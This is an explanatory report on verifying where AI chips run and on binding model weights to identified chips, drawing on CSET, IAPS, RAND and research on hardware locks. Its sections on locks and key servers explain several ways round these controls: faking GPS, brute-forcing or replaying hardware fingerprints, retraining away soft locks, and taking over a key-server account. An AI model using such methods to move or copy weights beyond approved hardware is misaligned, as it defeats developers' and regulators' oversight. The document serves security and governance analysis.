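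Published accuracy figures come from research on locating ordinary computers. According to the outline, Kohls and Diaz (2022) achieved a median error of less than 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues (2024) came close to that in the United States with 450. Both regions have dense, well-connected networks. Elsewhere, an internet provider may send traffic between two cities in the same country through a third country, which makes nearby chips look distant. IAPS puts the accuracy of such methods at 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions.

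At best, a chip can be located only to within about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays another outlet's account of CSET's study. A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. A circle of that radius around a town in Northern Virginia would contain dozens of data centres.

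A ping can usually confirm which country a chip is in, and often which metropolitan area, but the street address has to come from the registry. Pings can therefore show that no permitted chip has gone to another continent, but not that a chip is in a secure building rather than the one next door.

### GPS, inspections and records

IAPS puts the usual error of GPS at 3 to 100 metres, and of locating by mobile phone masts or wifi at 50 to 500 metres in most cities. Both depend on signals and reports that an owner can fake, and equipment for faking GPS costs as little as $200. Satellite signals also pass poorly through the walls of a data centre.

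Newer satellite services sign their signals, and O'Gara and colleagues think these signals may be harder to fake. The outline suggests adding them at sites near a border, where owners would have to install an antenna. But a genuine signal shows at most where the antenna is, and a long cable could connect the antenna to a chip in another building, so the inspector would still want a ping from the chip.

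A physical inspection can establish which building a chip is in. Inspectors can count the racks, test whether the machines work and ask each chip for a signature. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but too expensive for routine use, given the agency's small budget. In a cheaper version, staff carry a camera through the data centre while an auditor directs them over a live video link. The main risk is an AI-generated video feed, so the auditor might ask staff to open a particular server or hold up a code.

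Avellar and Grunewald also consider random return requests. BIS would choose some serial numbers and require the owners to send those chips to the nearest American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The deadline is short so that nobody has time to bring a chip back from abroad first.

How many chips an inspector needs to sample depends on how many are missing. Suppose 200 of 10,000 permitted chips are gone. A random sample of 30 has only a 45% chance of including at least one of them:

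1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45.

With a sample of 150, the chance rises to 95%. If 1,000 chips were missing, a sample of 30 would give about the same chance. Sampling is good at detecting large-scale diversion but poor at finding a handful of missing chips, which may be all someone needs to run a model. Pings, by contrast, can cover every chip that is online.

Inventory records and shipping documents are the cheapest evidence and the easiest to forge. Avellar and Grunewald give document checks their lowest rating for effectiveness and consider them useful mainly against people of low or moderate sophistication. They also note that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq's facilities in the 1980s but failed to detect the country's secret nuclear weapons programme. Pings have a similar limit because they can only reach chips the inspector knows about, though this matters less for a model bound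 to identified chips.

### CSET's assessment

In a CSET study published in September 2026, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen judged location methods for verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. GPS, for example, is accurate but insecure, and physical inspections are hard to repeat every day for millions of chips. They concluded that pings and physical inspections were the most feasible methods. They considered pings more robust than GPS-like methods, inventory tools, video inspections and mail-in inspections, and cheaper than physical inspections as the number of chips grows. Avellar and Grunewald view mail-in inspections more favourably and rate random return requests as highly as pings.

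CSET prefers centralised pings, with inspectors visiting the sites that look suspicious. "Centralised" means that one body would know the intended location of every chip and be responsible for checking it, however often the chip changed hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. If each owner were responsible, a resale could leave nobody in charge. CSET would also have a BIS-certified third party run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. It advises regulators to let companies try different methods and to impose a single one, if at all, only after a test period.

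CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The IAPS study had been more optimistic in 2024, when it estimated that a purely software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats that estimate and says it assumes several dozen landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same IAPS study, allow up to $1 million for the firmware alone and another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Transformer explains the landmark figure as 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each per year. At that price, even forty landmarks would cost $1 million a year, so the lowest estimate probably depends on much cheaper servers.

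None of these sums is large compared with the price of the chips. If one model's 10,000 permitted chips were in forty data centres, each with its own landmark, the landmarks would cost about $100 per chip per year. An H100 cost $34,000 at release. Inspectors' salaries and following up false alarms would add to the total, and could well cost more than the landmark servers.

CSET expects location verification to help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, but stresses that the method has significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention. The account relayed by Voltgrid News includes two problems besides the limit of about 20 miles. A ping can't show who is using a chip, which matters when the user rents it from another country, and well-resourced opponents could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

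A source of leads can be useful even if it misses many chips, but the location premise requires the inspector to know where every permitted chip is. An inspector watching forty buildings could come fairly close to that with hourly pings and regular visits. Covering all the world's AI chips would be a much larger task, and CSET doesn't promise that it would succeed.

### Nvidia's software and the dispute over feasibility

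Nvidia introduced its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 as an option for customers. A small program on the customer's servers collects data on the chips' condition and inventory, and the tool combines these data with communication delays to estimate where the chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the purpose was to let customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits.

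Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025. Voltgrid News points out that the announcement gave no starting date, did not list the affected chips, and did not explain what would happen to a company that refused. Voltgrid News also reports that the attestation Fleet Intelligence relies on works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That would exclude the H100, even though the prototype worked on one. Nvidia also runs the servers that measure the delays, a job CSET would give to a party that doesn't sell chips.

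By then, the feasibility of such tracking had been in dispute for a year and a half. In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that the technology was readily available and much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* noted that, according to two sources, Google's parent company, Alphabet, used something similar to protect its AI chips from theft.

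In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. It called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In an interview with MIT Technology Review that November, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

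Foster sponsors the bill, and his account of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself. Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later is stronger evidence, since a company is unlikely to require its customers to install a tool it thought couldn't work. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that described the new programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia also had other reasons to act, as its chief executive was about to face questions in Congress about chips that had reached China.

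It is clearly feasible to estimate which country a chip is in if the chip is switched on and connected and its owner cooperates. The association may have meant that a system covering every exported chip in every country is infeasible, and nobody has run one on that scale. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly argues that real-time tracking can't work at scale. It also argues that a chip's location means little without context, because a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This second point is a good one if the aim is to know who benefits from a chip, but it has less force if the aim is to know where a bound model can run, since that depends on where the chip is and not on who rents it.

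Nvidia's deployed system is also some way from being able to withstand a determined government. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Fleet Intelligence was helping to detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone. Smugglers can avoid the check by keeping their chips offline, unless someone notices that the chips are missing.

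## How a model can be tied to particular chips

Locating the approved chips is useful only if the model can't run on other chips. The most developed way to ensure this is for the developer to encrypt the weights and have a server give the key only to approved chips. Researchers have also tried building a lock into the model, so that its weights give sensible answers only on the right hardware. Companies already sell most of the parts needed for encryption, while built-in locks are still in early research.

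### Releasing the key to a listed chip

A chip has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them, and in this method it does so inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the hardware stops even the operating system from reading the TEE's memory, debugging tools don't work inside the TEE, and the TEE can produce an attestation that proves which program it is running. An administrator with full control of the server can start or stop the program but can't read the weights.

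A key server uses the attestation to decide whether to release the key. With a check against the permitted set added to the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the process has six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to the key server. The encrypted file can go into ordinary cloud storage.
2. An operator copies the encrypted file to a machine and starts a loading program inside the TEE. This program contains no secrets.
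3. The TEE creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. It sends the key server a signed attestation that includes the public key.
4. The key server checks the signature, compares the program with the approved versions and looks for the chip in the permitted set.
5. If everything matches, the server encrypts the weights' key with the TEE's public key and sends it back. Only this TEE has the private key that can open the message.
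6. The TEE decrypts the weights and runs the model.

Someone who steals the file or records the traffic gets only encrypted data. A chip that isn't on the list won't get the key, even if it sends a genuine attestation.

Current systems may lack the search for the chip in step 4. In Nvidia's reference design for running a developer's model on a customer's machines, the developer sets "approved measurements" (digests of the permitted software) and other conditions for releasing the key. The design's *Trust & Threat Model* doesn't mention a list of individual chips. A server that checked only the software would release the key to any genuine chip of a supported type. Adding a list should be a fairly small change, since the chip already proves its identity when it signs the attestation.

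In this design the key exists on the machine only while the TEE is running, so the chip has to request it again after every restart. This could also help with location, because an operator who wants to move a chip normally has to unplug it first, and the key server could refuse the next request until the chip has passed a location check near its registered address. But if the developer removes a chip from the list, the chip can keep running the model until somebody restarts it.

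Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key server. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. An inspector with access to the log would know which of the permitted chips had loaded the model and when.

### Extending the protection to AI chips

TEEs were at first a feature of general-purpose processors, but nearly all of a large model's computation runs on AI chips. Some AI chips, including the H100, now have a TEE too. The key server can send the key that decrypts the weights straight to the AI chip. It can also send the key to a TEE on the host server's CPU, which decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the AI chip, but then the key server has to trust both processors.

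If an AI chip has no TEE, the server can attach it to the CPU's TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "not airtight", because the weights travel from the CPU to the AI chip unencrypted. The permitted set also has to contain CPUs instead of AI chips, because the attestation comes from the CPU. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) points out that measuring the CPU provides no information about the accelerator attached to it. An inspector could still use the CPU's location, because the AI chip is normally in the same machine, but an operator might connect a device that records the weights.

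Large models complicate this further because they need several chips at once. For the trillion-weight model that fits on eight H100s, the key server would have to check all eight, since the location argument holds only if every chip that computes with the weights is in the permitted set. The connections between the chips also need protection, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave them out of their analysis and treat each AI chip as a separate device.

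Developers also use chips from several makers. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article, notes that Anthropic uses Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, each with a different security design, and concludes that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in. A developer could bind a model to only the best-protected type of chip, but then could not run it on its other chips.

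### What the method assumes

The TEE has to resist attacks by whoever has the machine. According to Nvidia, its design stops a server administrator from reading the weights in memory and a thief from taking unencrypted weights off a disk. It does not protect against physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which use by-products of a computation, such as its timing or power use, to work out a secret. Oesch and colleagues cite two attacks, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, that broke TEEs on ordinary processors by misusing the processors' power controls to cause errors. These attacks show that a TEE's resistance needs testing, but they are old and worked on particular products, so an H100 would not necessarily fail in the same way.

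This limit matters most if the opponent is a state. A 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels for model weights, the top two of which are for opponents up to the most capable states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise those two levels as requiring TEEs with protection against physical attack, a key that the TEE itself generates and stores, and audited code. By Nvidia's own description, its design doesn't meet the first requirement.

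The loading program also has to be trustworthy, because it can read the unencrypted weights and anyone who can make it run their own code can take them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all the parties to be able to audit the source code, compile it themselves and compare the result with the program in use. Even after developers fix a flaw in a new version, an attacker can start the old one on a permitted chip, obtain the key with a valid attestation and exploit the flaw. The key server can prevent this only if someone removes the old version from its approved list.

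The key server may be easier to break into than the chips. If the developer uses a cloud company's own key service, an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can find the encrypted weights and gain permission to decrypt them "with a simple policy edit", as Pattern Labs and Anthropic put it. The attacker could presumably use the same account to add a chip to the permitted set. A key server on the developer's own premises avoids dependence on the cloud company, but the developer then has to build it securely and connect it over an outside network. The third option Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe is to run the key server inside a TEE, where the key never leaves protected memory. This is in principle the safest of the three, but it is hard to engineer, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage.

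Finally, encryption has no effect on unencrypted copies that already exist. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chips encrypt the weights during training, so that researchers could train and test a model without ever having a copy that runs elsewhere. This would require rules confining high-risk training to chips with the locking mechanism.

### How far the method is in use

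The basic technology is already on sale. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer trusted execution environments (TEEs) in their clouds, and Nvidia publishes a design in which the developer delivers a fully encrypted model to a customer's data centre and keeps control of the weights. Nvidia's design comes close to binding a model to particular chips, but it lacks a list of those chips.

Most current uses of TEEs protect the customer's data rather than the model. In September 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere added TEEs to Model Vault, its service for companies, so that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider could read customers' prompts (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Such services are sometimes called private AI clouds. The same TEE can also protect the model if the developer encrypts the weights so that they can be decrypted only inside it. *Private AI clouds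 are the future of inference* argues that stealing the weights would then require breaking the same protections that keep users' questions private, and expects this arrangement to become the default. Anthropic cites both weight security and user privacy as reasons for its interest in this approach.

Running inference in TEEs is still far from the default. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers, handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day. Providers that use TEEs account for 0.5% or less of them, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). The share may differ outside OpenRouter. Miller also reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, which could greatly increase the total amount of inference run this way.

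A few proposals aim directly at tying weights to hardware. In 2024 OpenAI suggested encrypting weights for specific GPUs. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using TEEs for licences that would stop a customer from moving weights between devices, a use that is novel to its authors' knowledge. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

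None of these systems was built to show an outsider where a model runs. A developer that already uses attested key release would need to add the list of chips, a location check and some way for the inspector to confirm that the key server applies both.

### RAND's secure inference data centres

A developer can also tie a model to a building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for facilities that would protect trained models from the most advanced state attackers. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them through data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. For the most important components, it calls for formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that a component meets its specification.

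If weights can't leave such a building, anyone who knows its address knows where the model runs. This approach resembles the closely monitored data centres that Scher and Thiergart prefer to chip-level binding. Confining weights to a building works well with chip-level binding, because guards would make it harder to attack the chips physically, and TEEs are weakest against physical attacks.

RAND says that such centres can be built today with proven technology, but it also urges detailed design and prototyping, so the idea is still a proposal. Limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access would make the centres unsuitable for most commercial services. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They might also be hard to locate by ping, because a one-way link can't carry both the ping and the reply. The inspector would probably have to use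 a landmark server inside the building or visit in person.

### Soft and hard locks

A developer can change the weights so that they work properly only on certain hardware, instead of relying on a key server. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) defined two kinds of lock and tested early versions of both. They meant these locks to complement encryption and TEEs, and wrote that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own.

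Their definitions use two measures. P(m, h) is the performance of model m on hardware h, from 0 for random guessing up to 1, and T(m, h) is the time the model takes to run. A is the set of authorised hardware, U is all other hardware, and L(m) is the locked model. With either kind of lock, the model has to work normally on every authorised device a in A:

P(L(m), a) ≈ P(m, a) and T(L(m), a) ≈ T(m, a)

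A soft lock makes the model much worse or much slower on every unauthorised device u in U:

P(L(m), u) ≪ P(m, u) or T(L(m), u) ≫ T(m, u)

A hard lock makes it no better than a model that guesses at random:

P(L(m), u) ≈ P(m_random, u)

These conditions describe what happens when someone runs the locked file unaltered, not when an attacker first changes the file to remove the lock. A model can therefore meet the definition of a hard lock and still be easy to unlock, and the binding premise depends on how much work unlocking takes.

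### How well soft locks hold

Soft locks use differences in what chips do efficiently. Pruning, for example, sets a model's least important weights to zero, and some chips can save time by skipping the zeros. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, and chips differ in which short number formats they support. Clifford and colleagues retrained models to work well in an authorised form and badly in an unauthorised one, by minimising

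E(authorised) + λ × (ε − E(unauthorised))²

Here E is the model's error, ε is the large error the developer wants in the unauthorised form, and λ is the weight given to that aim. In one test, ResNet18, a small image classifier, sorted pictures into ten categories. Its accuracy was 93% in the authorised form and 10% after a quarter of its weights were pruned. Without the lock, the same pruning barely reduced its accuracy. The technique failed when the authorised and unauthorised forms were two different 8-bit number formats. Locking lowered ResNet18's accuracy from about 88% in both formats to 47% in the authorised one and about 41% in the other.

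An attacker can keep the model in its authorised form and imitate the missing hardware support in software. To measure the slowdown, Clifford and colleagues ran OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, on an Nvidia A6000 graphics card with real and with imitated support. Imitation reduced the speed at which the card processed a prompt to slightly more than half, from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens per second for pruned weights and from 3,505 to 1,865 for a short number format.

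An attacker can also get around the lock by retraining the model. For image models locked against 50% pruning, retraining for about five epochs (passes through the training data) restored most of the lost accuracy, while creating the lock had taken 25 epochs. Models locked against 5% or 25% pruning didn't recover fully. The attacker also needs suitable training data, which may be hard to get. In some configurations, though, adding random noise to the weights was enough to recover much of the accuracy.

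A soft lock may discourage a company from running a copied model on cheaper chips to save money, but it is too weak to establish where inference happens. If a stolen model runs at half speed, a thief with sixteen chips can do what the owner does with eight, and the inspector won't know where any of the sixteen are.

### Hard locks and the length of the fingerprint

For a hard lock, the developer measures some feature of the hardware and uses this fingerprint as a key to scramble the weights. The authorised machine measures the same feature whenever it loads the model, so nobody has to store or send the key. A ResNet18 model locked this way was 95.4% accurate with the right fingerprint and 10% accurate with any other, which is what random guessing among ten categories would achieve.

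How hard such a lock is to break depends on how many fingerprints an attacker has to try. A fingerprint with b bits has at most 2ᵇ possible values. Clifford and colleagues measured the processor time needed per guess for three ways of scrambling the weights:

| Scrambling method | Time per guess | All guesses at 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AES, a standard cipher | 0.3 s | 3.6 days |
| AES with disguised output | 1.3 s | 16 days |
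| Shuffling the weights | 2.7 s | 33 days |

For plain AES, the search would take 0.3 s × 2²⁰ ≈ 315,000 seconds. At 256 bits, it would take about 10⁶⁹ years, which makes it infeasible.

Plain AES is the quickest to break because a wrong guess is easy to recognise. Real weights mostly cluster around zero, whereas decrypting with the wrong key produces evenly spread noise. With the other two methods, wrong guesses look like plausible weights, so the attacker has to run the model to check each guess. Each check takes longer with a larger model, so the advantage over plain AES should grow with model size.

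The 20-bit figure comes from the clock fingerprint, which counts the clock cycles a GPU takes to do a fixed series of additions. A thousand processors would cut the 3.6-day search to about five minutes. An attacker also wouldn't need to try all million possible values, because the value depends on the type of GPU and its software. The paper lists only twelve fixed values for the dozens of configurations it tested, apart from two older GPU types whose values vary. Trying all twelve against the small model would take less than four seconds.

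An attacker could also rent an authorised type of GPU and measure the fingerprint directly. Clifford and colleagues exclude this from their threat model, which assumes that the attacker has the locked model but not the authorised hardware. That assumption is reasonable for a thief who has only the model file, but it fits an international agreement poorly, because the party under inspection has the permitted chips.

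### Key-dependent training and its successors

An earlier approach puts a secret key into the chip instead of measuring a natural feature. In *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) trained networks to work only with that key. Each bit of the key determines whether the chip flips the sign of a particular value inside the network, and training adapts the weights to the resulting pattern of flips. The developer can then publish the weights, because the network's accuracy drops by 73% to 80% without the key.

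Later researchers recovered information about the key without reading it from the chip. According to Oesch and colleagues, the researchers used the published weights, the model's design and answers from a working copy. Keeping the key inside a secure chip is therefore not enough if others can infer it from the weights.

The 2020 method also works poorly on language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *LLA* that it degraded them only slightly in most settings, and designed a replacement. Language models contain a few unusually large internal values that matter much more than the rest. LLA identifies the parts of one layer that produce them and rearranges the weights there to fit a secret order. A small circuit in the chip uses the key to put the internal values into the same order. With the wrong key, values are multiplied by weights meant for other values, and the model produces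 nonsense.

Li and colleagues tested LLA on four language models with about four to eight billion weights. Wrong keys made all four unusable, and a key of 7,168 bits added less than 0.1% to the computation. They also tried to recover the right order of the models' internal values by comparing the locked model's output with that of a working copy. The best attack put 86% of the values back in place when the lock covered 256 of them, but no attack restored more than 38% when it covered 8,192. Each attack was limited to two hours on a workstation with one GPU, so the results are little evidence of what a well-funded laboratory could do in a month.

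The lock affects only one layer, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power could train a substitute for that layer. The method also needs a locking circuit in the chip, so it can't protect models on chips already in data centres.

### A type of chip or one particular chip

How much an inspector can learn about a model's location from a lock depends on how many chips can open it. If a model is locked to the H100 as a type, every H100 in the world can open the lock, including those smuggled into China, so the inspector learns only that the model is on some H100. To infer its location, the inspector would have to find every H100, which would remove most of the advantage of binding.

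The clock fingerprint doesn't even single out one product. In tests by Clifford and colleagues, the RTX 3090, a card for video games, had the same fingerprint as the A6000, a professional card based on the same chip design. The other fingerprint they tested uses tiny rounding errors in long calculations. They suggest at one point that it can identify individual devices, but in their tests, different GPUs of the same model gave the same result when running the same software.

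Attested key release can have the same weakness. If the key server accepts any genuine chip with approved software, the model is tied only to a type of chip, however strong the encryption is. The inspector gets a list of places only if the server checks each chip's individual identity. Tying the model to a type might be enough for a custom chip that its maker never sells and keeps in a few known buildings, but then the inspector is relying mostly on the maker's control of the chips.

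LLA could tie a model to a group of chips that share a key or to individual chips. Each file of weights works with only one key, so all chips that run the same file need the same key, and extracting it from any of them would unlock the model everywhere. To lock the model to individual chips, the developer would have to give each chip its own key and prepare a matching file. With 10,000 chips that would be a nuisance but probably not a large expense, because LLA needs no retraining.

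A physical fingerprint can identify a single chip if it comes from random variations in manufacturing. Engineers call this kind of fingerprint a physical unclonable function, or PUF. When SRAM, a common type of memory, is powered on, each cell settles on 0 or 1, and many cells favour the same value every time. The pattern differs from chip to chip and can provide more than 256 bits. Clifford and colleagues propose it as one fingerprint, but they note in their April 2025 poster that it "requires missing firmware support", meaning that the software that starts the GPU doesn't currently let anyone read the pattern.

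*Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) surveys 37 schemes for obtaining such fingerprints from existing devices without changing the hardware. Some use start-up patterns in SRAM, which are normally readable only while the device is starting. Others push a processor beyond its normal speed and record the errors it makes, but nobody has demonstrated this on an unmodified commercial processor. In an experimental GPU version, responses from different GPUs differed in about 56% of their bits, close to the ideal of 50%, but repeated responses from one GPU differed in about 10%. A key has to be the same every time, so the device must correct this variation, and few studies measure how much secrecy remains after the correction.

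Li and Merchant warn that an attacker who controls a device's operating system or firmware may be able to record the fingerprint and replay it later, which better measurements won't prevent. The holder of a permitted chip often has that control, and could read the fingerprint once and use it to unscramble the weights on any machine. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a more thorough approach that builds the fingerprint into the circuits that do the arithmetic, so that the weights work only on one piece of silicon. This requires new chips, so for existing ones an identity key inside a TEE is the more practical basis for an individual lock.

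### The weights must be decrypted somewhere

A model's weights must be decrypted somewhere for it to run, so one could object that encryption only delays a determined attacker. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for inference at the necessary scale and speed.

Without binding, unencrypted weights may be on disks, in backups and in the memory of any server that runs the model, where an administrator can copy them in minutes. With attested key release, they should be readable only inside the TEEs of listed chips. To steal them, an attacker then needs a flaw in the TEE or the loading program, control of the key server, or physical access to a permitted chip and the skill to exploit it. That puts the weights out of reach of many criminals and most dishonest employees.

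Binding and location also support each other. Physical attacks on chips usually take time and equipment. An inspector who knows which forty buildings hold the permitted chips can require guards, cameras and seals there, and can notice if a chip disappears for a week. Nobody could organise that protection for a model that might be running anywhere.

The objection is much stronger if the chips belong to the opponent. A government can remove a chip from its own data centre, take it apart and try again with another if it fails. If it has 10,000 permitted chips, it needs to succeed with only one. Binding then requires chips that destroy their keys when opened, foreign inspectors on site, or both. No product now on sale has been shown to withstand this kind of attack.

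Oesch and colleagues distinguish between copying a locked model, recovering usable weights from it and continuing to send it questions. Sending questions to a permitted chip doesn't threaten the location argument, because the inference still happens on that chip. But an attacker may not need the weights and could instead use the answers to train an imitation, which can run anywhere.

### Failed chips, replacements and software updates

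At the American supercomputing centre's replacement rate, a set of 10,000 chips would need a new one about every eight days. With attested key release, each replacement is mostly administrative. The developer removes the old chip from the permitted set, adds the new one and checks where it is, while the encrypted file stays the same. The inspector should also find out what happened to the old chip. If it was reported as broken but still works, it may be able to run the model until it next restarts, and its identity key may still be worth extracting.

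Replacing a failed chip is harder if the developer has scrambled the weights with that chip's fingerprint, because the fingerprint is lost with the chip and that copy of the weights can no longer be read. The developer has to make a new copy for the replacement chip from a master copy, which must be kept safe from thieves. Fingerprints also drift as chips age. Clifford and colleagues suggest that locks could tolerate small changes, but a more tolerant lock would also accept less accurate guesses from an attacker.

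Software updates can also lock out legitimate users. The clock fingerprint of one version of the H100 changed from 3f67c to 4787c when Clifford and colleagues used newer versions of Nvidia's CUDA software and PyTorch, a common program for running models. A model locked to the first value would have stopped working after a routine update. The developer would have to issue a new locked copy for each combination of chip and software, or keep machines on old software that may have security flaws.

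With a key server, an update changes the digest in the attestation, and the server won't release the key until somebody approves the new version. The developer has to approve the new version, update the machines and then withdraw approval from the old one. Machines that restart can't load the model if the developer withdraws approval too early, but waiting too long lets an attacker use any flaw the update was meant to fix.

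The key server can also fail. Chips that have already loaded the model would keep running, but after a power cut a whole data centre might be unable to start again. A backup server would reduce that risk, but it would give attackers a second place where they could steal the key or change the list.

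## Which inference stays out of view

Encryption and key servers protect only the weights that a developer has secured with them, and plenty of inference uses other weights. Some are copies of a bound model's weights made before it was tied to identified chips, and some belong to imitations of that model. Others come from developers who never tied their models to chips.

### Copies made before binding

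During training, a developer's computers regularly save the weights to disk so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Researchers make more copies to test and compress the model, and may send some to cloud companies or outside testers. If the developer encrypts the weights only on release day, all the earlier copies still run on any suitable chips. A copy saved a few days before the end of training is nearly as good as the finished model.

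Binding doesn't cover these copies. The developer can delete the ones it knows about but can't prove that no others exist, so encrypting the weights during training is more reliable.

Leaks of this kind require no skill with hardware. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model only with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Both leaks became public because someone published the files, and a thief who kept them private might never have been noticed.

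### Fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data, such as a company's own documents. Full fine-tuning changes every weight slightly and produces a new file as large as the original. Binding covers the new file only if the fine-tuning program runs inside a trusted execution environment on permitted chips and encrypts the result before saving it. If the key server approved a program that saved unencrypted weights, a customer could fine-tune the model very slightly and obtain an unbound copy.

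A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a table of weights W, the corrected table is

W′ = W + B × A

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. With B 16 columns wide and A 16 rows high, the two together contain 256,000, or 0.4% as many. The correction is useless without W, so even if a customer publishes it, anyone who wants to use it still needs a permitted chip. Binding therefore covers these versions as long as nobody saves W′ in plain form.

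### Models trained on a bound model's answers

A model distilled from a bound model's answers has its own weights and doesn't need a key, so binding doesn't show where it runs. The original developer can't prevent distillation by keeping the answers on the permitted chips, because customers pay to receive them.

The amount of inference involved can be small. Someone collecting a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would need two billion tokens. The 10,000 permitted chips in the earlier example, at 1,000 tokens per second each, could produce them in 200 seconds. If the requests were spread over several weeks and thousands of accounts, they would be hard to pick out from ordinary traffic. Binding helps a little, because all the answers have to come from chips whose operator can keep logs.

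In a joint report on distillation in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China wrote that federal investigations had found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models. The committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on such extraction. How much is hard to say, because the same developers also do strong research of their own.

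### Published weights and who uses them

Binding can't cover a model whose weights are already public. The committees spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models, drawing on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. They found that the models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where the model came from.

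IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures would not show any of this use.

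Three companies are too few to estimate a national share, but they show that a lot of unbound inference is lawful and runs on ordinary rented or company servers. An inspector could learn about it by asking, and the committees recommend something close to that. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their proposals include an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They also propose an American programme to develop open-weight models. That might reduce dependence on China, but the models would be just as hard to locate because anyone could download them.

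### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models running in unknown locations would be less of a concern if they were far behind the closed models that developers might bind to identified chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI measured a lag of four months, which corresponds to 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate, from October 2025, of about three months.

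*How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Some open models probably do well on public benchmarks partly because their developers prepared for those tests, so the longer lag may be closer to what users would notice.

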